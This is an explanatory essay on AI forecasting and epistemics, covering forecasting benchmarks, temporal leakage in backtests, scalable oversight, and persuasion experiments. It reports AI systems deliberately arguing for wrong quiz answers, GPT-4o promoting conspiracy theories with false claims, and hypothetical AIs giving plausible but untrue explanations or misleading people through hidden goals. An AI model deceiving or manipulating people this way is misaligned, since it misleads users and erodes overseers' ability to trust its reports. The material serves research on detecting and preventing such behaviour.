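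Public competitions show a similar trend. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reverses that view and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in late August. FRI has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Alexander was still citing the July comparison on 19 November, and there seem to be no newer results. For now, the evidence from both benchmarks supports near-parity on questions that resolve within months and can already be researched in public sources.

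### Questions that AI writes and answers

FutureSearch has built a question-writing system of the kind Finnveden recommends. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web access turned each into several rough questions, and another added exact rules for deciding the answer. Separate agents then checked whether each question rewarded good judgement, whether it was ambiguous, and whether an AI could look up the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three passed. These checks and the removal of duplicates cut 14,073 questions to 1,499.

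Several months later, three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion when the three disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the answers by hand found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system gets about 5% of answers wrong and that about 4% of its questions are too flawed to use, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Both estimates are rough, and the true figures could be twice as high. Checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would take about eight weeks full-time.

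A 5% error rate in recording outcomes can matter for Brier scores. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to an event that doesn't happen, and the system wrongly records that it did. The model scores 0.81 on that question instead of 0.01. Two such mistakes in 100 questions would raise its average by 0.016, slightly more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) in the FutureSearch test. Ranking models on the same questions is safer, because a wrongly recorded outcome usually affects all of them. The FutureSearch ranking also matched the models' general ability, with GPT-5 Mini next at 0.155, then Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179.

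Some kinds of question probably have more errors than others. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggled to search databases that require filling in a form, and to confirm that an obscure event had *not* happened. Sanctions lists and minor procurement decisions are typical examples. A funder who wants questions about policy should therefore expect an above-average error rate and budget for people to check the answers.

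Bosse and colleagues have already used the same system as a small version of Finnveden's lab. They had a model break 500 of the questions into smaller ones and forecast those before giving a final answer. Its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the method scored better in 94% of simulated resamples of the questions. However, the research on the smaller questions was done two days later than the rest, so more recent news may explain part of the improvement.

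The results also show why lessons may not transfer to longer ranges. Only 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%. When a large institution had announced a plan, it almost never carried it out within three months, because such institutions move slowly. A model that learned to discount announcements would do better on these questions, but it might do worse over ten years, by which time many of the same plans could have gone ahead. For the lesson to be useful at long range, the lab has to learn that the institutions were slow, not only that the answer was usually no.

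Researchers also train models on automatically generated questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains on 100,000 questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. Its best system, which combined seven training runs, scored 0.190 on recent questions and beat much larger frontier models of the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates up to three questions from each news article, and *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a comparison model on 52,183 questions of this type.

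So far, this work mainly covers the short-range part of Finnveden's design. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of past events on which developers can train and test forecasting agents, the median training task involves forecasting only eight days ahead. Questions written from articles after the fact also favour events that were worth reporting, which could teach a model to overestimate how likely events are. FutureSearch avoids this bias by writing its questions before anyone knows the answers, but it then has to wait for the answers before it can use the questions.

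### Testing forecasters on the past

Past-casting means testing a forecaster on events that have already happened while hiding all information about the outcome. It could fill the gap in long-range data. A model with no information from after 2015 could make ten-year forecasts today, and researchers could score them immediately. Finnveden recommends early work on the practical problems because they have proved surprisingly hard to solve.

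One difficulty is dating web pages. Finnveden suggests checking whether a page appears in old copies of the web, reading its metadata, or asking an AI to guess from the content, then comparing the methods with one another. The methods don't need to be perfect, but mistaking a new page for an old one is the more serious error, because the forecaster may learn the outcome from it. The opposite mistake only loses the forecaster some evidence.

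The second mistake is common with search engines. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 old Metaculus questions and used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

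The leaks came about in several ways:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

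El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model either clean or leaky pages for 93 questions. It scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. This gap exaggerates the typical effect of leaks, since the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

Much smaller leaks can still mislead. Suppose a forecaster's true average score on 100 questions is 0.20, but leaks make 10 of its answers perfect. If those 10 would otherwise have been average, its score falls to 0.18. That drop of 0.02 is larger than the 0.017 gap between AI and superforecasters in early 2026.

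Partial leaks do almost as much damage as full ones, because the Brier score squares the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the right answer removes *w*(2 − *w*) of its Brier score. A hint that moves it halfway therefore gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. In the invented example, ten such hints would lower the average from 0.20 to 0.185.

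Even without a search tool, a model may have learned the outcome during training. Testers usually check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only events that the models couldn't have seen, and four still failed. Models have more information about the period close to the end of their training, so their forecasts get worse for later events even when nothing has leaked.

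Testing on more questions can't fix this. If a model has an error score of *m* on events before its cutoff, and would have scored *m*₀ without leakage, the leakage is *m*₀ − *m*. But testers observe only *m*, so the leakage could be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Testers can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. With these methods, they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. Past-casting is therefore usable if testers can make such comparisons.

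Researchers have several ways to reduce leaks through search. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses static monthly snapshots of the news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps live search but adds an AI that screens the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a modern search engine may rank old pages using information about what later became important. Filters can't easily remove that bias, which is a reason to prefer snapshots.

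Snapshots can only be used if they already exist, so they help most with recent events. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in about 46% of the pages returned for questions from 2021, and about 27% for questions from 2025. Leaks through live search are therefore probably worst for long-range tests, which need the oldest evidence.

### Models that have never seen the future

The more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Several such models now exist. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a series that includes a model trained only on text up to 1999, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another series with yearly cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff. The same paper mentions earlier models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest of which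 has four billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that limiting the training text reduces performance.

Comparing a weak model with an ordinary model of the same size can show how much the ordinary one gains from training on later information. But a weak model may be unable to follow the reasoning methods that would work best for a strong forecaster, so testing them on it can't show which those are. Later information can also get past a careful cutoff. The 1913 survey mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had still picked up information about the presidency in 1936.

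Finnveden proposes training a large model on its data in date order. Developers could save copies along the way, each trained only on data up to a certain date. Finnveden doesn't know whether this would make the model worse, since developers normally mix their data, or better, since it would constantly be trained on later events that it couldn't have memorised. Developers who want to train on the same text several times would also have to choose between finishing with each period before moving on and spreading the repetitions out.

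A company can't put the training data in date order once a model is trained, and it is unlikely to risk the method on an expensive model without evidence from smaller ones. Someone therefore has to run small trials well before the large model is trained. A researcher outside the AI companies could do this, but it will lead to strong date-limited models only if a company adopts the method. Tests that reach back a century or more are harder because there is too little old text. Developers would need synthetic text, and the modern models that write it could include information about later events.

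### What parity leaves untested

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. AI nearly matches human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that is weak evidence that it can answer conditional ones. AI did badly on FRI's earlier test of conditional forecasts, and FRI is now preparing a benchmark for them. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI is still worse at these forecasts than top superforecasters, and expect it to improve gradually. Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions for future work, although they consider them especially valuable for decisions.

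An accurate conditional forecast can still be a bad guide to decisions. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. The correct answer may be yes just because a bad economy helped them win and then continued. Someone choosing between policies needs to know what the choice itself would cause, and no one can observe what would have followed from the other choice. FRI is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to governments.

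Long-range forecasts are still almost entirely untested, and forecasts of AI progress have done badly even over a few months. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. AI then solved one, so the forecast scores 0.90, close to the worst possible. A single miss proves little, but Alexander's case rests on years of errors in the same direction.

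The questions on the benchmarks may also be easier than the ones that matter. Good Judgment says that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data, while some ForecastBench market questions are about things like goals scored at the World Cup. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates in which an AI forecaster matched the market but didn't beat it, and by its own account relied heavily on market prices. A minister asking about an unsigned treaty will rarely have a market price to start from. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these criticisms, but the one about market prices is hard to dismiss, because FRI's baseline models scored low without them. The best systems have tools that those models lacked, and would probably do better.

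Good Judgment has proposed a competition in which public and private decision-makers supply the questions, the questions cover several time ranges, and forecasters can update their answers. If the organisers also left out any question with a public price, a funder could learn far more from it than from another comparison on ordinary questions.

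## Making AI answers trustworthy when people cannot check them

An AI can learn a great deal that its developer never sees. Finnveden's 2024 Forethought essay gives the example of an AI that learns to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but the developer would see only the predicted prices. If the AI predicted that a bank would soon fail, it would lower its forecast for the bank's shares without giving a reason.

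Finnveden uses the term "aligned capabilities" for knowledge that developers can put to use themselves. The developer in the example can use the AI's knowledge to trade, but not to advise a regulator about which banks need help. Asking for explanations doesn't solve this. If the developer rewards explanations that seem right, the AI will learn to produce them whether or not they match its knowledge.

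### Getting at what an AI knows

Finnveden recommends research on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and eliciting latent knowledge, which overlap a good deal.

Scalable oversight is a set of methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge work they could not judge alone. Suppose an AI gives a 100-step argument that a bank will fail, and a regulator has time to check only ten steps. If 20 steps are wrong, ten random checks will find at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one step is wrong, the chance is 10%, even if the whole conclusion depends on it. Random checks are therefore much better at catching careless work than at catching a single planted error. A second AI could improve the odds by looking for the weakest steps, and the regulator would then judge its criticisms. If those judgements are good enough, developers can use them to train the first AI.

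In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Researchers can study this today by having a small model label the training data for a large one. Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large one would get 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model instead gets 80% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. Researchers hope people could supervise AI more capable than themselves this way, although people's mistakes may differ from a small model's.

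The Alignment Research Center uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can reward honesty directly. The stock-market developer could train the AI on questions whose answers people already know. But the AI could answer all of them correctly either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a well-informed person would say. The two methods' answers would differ only on questions people can't check, such as whether a healthy-looking bank is hiding losses.

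Finnveden expects these methods to help understanding more than building, because they should help most where feedback is poor. AI companies also need them to train their own models, and Finnveden noted that Anthropic and DeepMind already had scalable oversight teams in 2024. An outside funder would probably add more by testing the methods on policy questions than on code.

One experiment gives an idea of how people do without such help. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid 888 people to answer a ten-question quiz with two options per question, as described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the advice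 might not be helpful and weren't allowed to search the web.

When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time and a human 85.1% of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's advantage was therefore about 3.5 percentage points when it was truthful and 10.3 when it was deceptive. On these figures, if Claude and the human persuaders were equally honest, quiz takers would do better with Claude only if the advice was truthful at least three-quarters of the time.

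Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders didn't, so people can learn to be wary. But Claude misled the quiz takers on about half the questions. An adviser that was honest about everything except a few important matters would give people far less reason to be suspicious.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Finnveden also wants AI to be much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, which he calls asymmetric persuasion. The methods above could help by letting people reject unsupported claims from an AI and still believe those backed by an argument they had spot-checked.

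Finnveden wondered whether honesty training was the only reason models favoured the truth in the Google DeepMind evaluation mentioned earlier. Rohin Shah of DeepMind told him that, as far as Shah knew, the researchers had no trouble getting the model to lie.

Newer evidence is less reassuring. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the first of which is the conspiracy experiment discussed earlier. The table shows how far average belief in the conspiracy theories moved on a 100-point scale in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

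| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it | Fall divided by rise | Clearly false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 5.9% |

On average, the model was not clearly better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them until the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. That instruction cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds and left its power to debunk them roughly intact. A company can easily add this safeguard, but someone who wants to mislead people can leave it out. OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o made almost no difference, though the later GPT-5.2 nearly always refused to promote a conspiracy.

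Even the model instructed to be accurate raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of them false. Some of that increase may come from the false claims that remained. But a model can also mislead by choosing which true things to mention, and a test that only counts false statements won't detect this.

Some of the other results suggest that accurate information had an advantage. In the first study, 16% of people who talked to the debunking AI changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked to the AI that promoted the theory. After a later conversation corrected the false claims, belief was 5.8 points below its starting level. Debunking also changed what people wrote in mock social media posts, while promoting the theory had little effect on the posts.

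Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from the amount of information it provides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI was no more persuasive than expert humans once the researchers limited its output. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage, and also helped explain why some human persuaders did better than others. Costello and colleagues counted about 35 claims per conversation, more than anyone is likely to look up while chatting. People may therefore be responding to evidence they can't realistically check, and tools that check claims for them could help a lot.

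### Experiments that can't wait

Finnveden wants experiments on which arguments and which kinds of conversation with AI lead people towards the truth. One model is a proposal by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, to train AIs to manipulate people, see which techniques they use, and learn to detect those techniques. Finnveden proposes applying the same idea to forecasting by studying deliberately misleading advisers. If people who take their advice make terrible forecasts, we should assume that an AI with hidden goals could mislead us about anything more than a few days ahead. It could probably do so in the short term too, in rare, high-stakes situations.

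These experiments are more urgent than most of the forecasting work. Past-casting can work for models, but researchers can't make people forget what has happened. A trial of one-year forecasts with human participants therefore takes a year, however much computing power is available. If the trial starts after governments already depend on AI advice, the results may come too late.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports trials of AI debunking run 3 to 11 days after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 6 to 8 days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death, but had no clear effect on trust in the explanation of the attempt on Trump. The researchers suggest that there may not have been a clear official explanation to trust yet. The time for running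 such trials can be short, since nobody could repeat these now on people who don't know what came out later.

Quizzes and conspiracy theories also differ from the questions Finnveden cares about most. He expects results to differ between technical questions, such as whether some code contains a backdoor, and political ones that draw on many fields, such as what would follow from a US deal with China on AI. In a closer test, policy analysts would forecast the answers to questions that resolve in six months, with the help of a randomly assigned honest or misleading AI adviser. Half of each group would also get a second AI that criticises the first. Comparing Brier scores would show whether the critic protects people from bad advice and whether it reduces the benefit of good advice.

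*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used two methods worth copying. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they could compare how many claims each prompt produced with how much it changed people's opinions. They also measured accuracy separately from persuasion. A project that measures only persuasion could make AI better at misleading people.

### Rules for AI that does research

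The essay's other category of work concerns norms. For AI that does original research, Finnveden wants developers to be open about how it reached its results, and he wants those results censored as little as possible. He also wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to check the methods. Groups with different politics could inspect the same project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers agree.

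Convergence would be weaker evidence if the groups used similar training data. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that overlapping data and similar objectives could lead AI systems to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. Groups that disagree politically should therefore check one another's data as well as compare answers.

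Marchal and colleagues want AI to show that it is competent in a field, to behave honestly and humbly, and to make claims that others could disprove if they were false. To make this possible, an AI would give an audit trail of its evidence, its tools and how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would make its conclusion fail. The researchers also recommend keeping "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted.

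They acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. Long explanations can also make people rely on a system too much, because simply seeing an explanation inspires confidence. An audit trail may therefore be more useful to professional checkers than to ordinary readers, which is another reason to have checkers whom different groups trust.

One such checker could be a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to inform decisions, or reviews how other parts of government use it. Finnveden compares this to the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its reliance on a budget office under the president. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. Finnveden says he knows little else about its record. The precedent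 suggests that an agency can earn trust across parties, though forecasting the effects of a new kind of AI treaty would be harder than forecasting the cost of a bill.

### Rules for AI that talks to people

Finnveden wants companies whose AI answers people's questions to publish how their models decide what to say. He also wants independent evaluators to report how many of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. The evaluators could also check whether the model becomes evasive, or changes its tone or sources, when a question touches on politics or its developer's business.

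Another of his tests measures whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. This seems especially valuable given the conspiracy experiments, because it could detect a model that misleads people with true statements.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) develops the idea into "epistemic virtue evals", public tests of how far people can trust an AI's judgement:

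- A flip test swaps the names in an otherwise identical case, for example a dispute between the AI's maker and a competitor. The verdict should stay with the facts and not follow the names.
- A sycophancy test reverses which answer would flatter the user.
- A calibration test scores the model's stated probabilities against outcomes.
- A "pedantic mode" test extracts every claim a careful reader could attribute to the model and checks each one.

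Flip tests are a good place to start because nobody needs to know the right answer to run one. However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Forethought suggests varying the tests from time to time so that developers can't simply train models to pass them.

Finnveden thinks some laws might help. One could, for example, stop Walmart from paying OpenAI to make ChatGPT more positive about Walmart, while still letting Walmart run its own chatbot on OpenAI's technology. Another could stop AI from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. He is more wary of banning blatant falsehoods. Such a ban might be good if officials judged cases reasonably and set a high bar for "blatant", but it could be very bad if it became a tool for pushing political agendas.

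AI companies have come closest to following his proposals on transparency. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Evaluators can test models against these documents, but the documents don't show whether the models comply. Independent researchers have also tested models for political bias, though the large study discussed earlier measured approval rather than accuracy.

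Advertising will test the norm against paid bias. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would try out adverts in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence the answers. Finnveden wants the law to require this, but for now it depends on the company's word. A flip test could check whether OpenAI keeps its promise by comparing what ChatGPT says about advertisers with what it says about similar companies that don't advertise.

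A US executive order also shows why Finnveden's warning about laws matters. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Few people would object to those aims, but the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid, so one side of a political dispute helped define neutrality. The order covers only what the government buys, so it is narrower than a law on what AI may say, but a large customer can still influence how companies train their models.

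### Tools that mislead and tools that stay in place

In their April 2026 article for Forethought, Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt name epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in as the two biggest risks of rapid progress in AI for epistemics. Epistemic misalignment means that a tool steers beliefs away from the truth without its users or makers noticing. This can happen even if the AI isn't power-seeking. For example, if developers train a tool for conceptual research on answers that people find helpful, it may become persuasive instead of accurate.

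The authors imagine wrong answers leading people to hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat conscious ones. Using AI to judge the answers may not solve the problem, since errors in the first AI could grow as it helps to train later ones. The authors recommend theoretical work on what it means for a tool to be well calibrated when nobody can look up the answer, and practical work on how current tools fail. They say they have no clear picture of what the solutions look like.

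Trust lock-in happens when people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because it is already established. Someone with an agenda could build such a tool on purpose. The authors think the more likely cause is a mediocre early product that gains users before anything better exists and then recommends itself over its rivals. They worry most about tools that track misinformation, because a widely trusted tool for judging what is true has a lot of influence.

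Experiments give mixed evidence on how easily this could happen. Quiz takers followed Claude less as its advice proved unreliable, but people in the conspiracy studies came to trust AI more after it had misled them. This may be because only the quiz takers could tell when the AI was wrong. The contrast supports the authors' main remedy, which is to make tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work and settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. They also warn that if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, people who don't worry about it will gain the advantage of being first.

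### Are partial measures enough?

Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt note that Wei Dai has described the danger of misguided foundations as a problem of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai commented on the article that solving metaphilosophy seems to be the only way to become justifiably confident that the danger is gone, though the world might also get lucky. One of the two replied that they were aiming for something in between, a set of measures that each help somewhat and might be enough with some luck. They had avoided the term "metaphilosophy" partly because solving it seems so difficult.

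Dai worried that AI company leaders or voters would read the article and conclude that the companies could probably handle the problem. The author answered that people often propose partial measures for problems such as climate change without implying that these would solve everything. Dai thought the comparison failed because most readers already know the broad outline of the climate problem. Dai also asked how much risk would remain if the measures had plenty of resources. The author did not give an estimate, which is the most important number missing from the exchange for someone deciding how much to spend on the measures.

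Dai has explained elsewhere why more AI help might not be enough. Every philosophical argument leads to objections, which lead to replies, so the number of arguments grows exponentially. Someone has to judge which are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. AI could produce far more arguments than people can read, which would tempt people to let AI draw the conclusions too.

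Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that philosophy could advance quickly because it doesn't depend on the physical world, and that AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. Dai has similarly suggested that philosophy might speed up more than science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. These are good reasons to expect AI could become competent at philosophy, but we would still need a way to know when it had.

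Finnveden doubted that even solving metaphilosophy would be enough, since people might not care about doing philosophy well. Dai thought a solution could help with that too, as a better understanding of mathematics and science had led more people to care about doing them well. Dai would like to pause AI development now, partly to work on these problems. Finnveden agreed that slower development would probably help at the moment, but doubted that even a very long pause would make the risk very low, because it is hard to know whether society's epistemics would improve or worsen over several decades.
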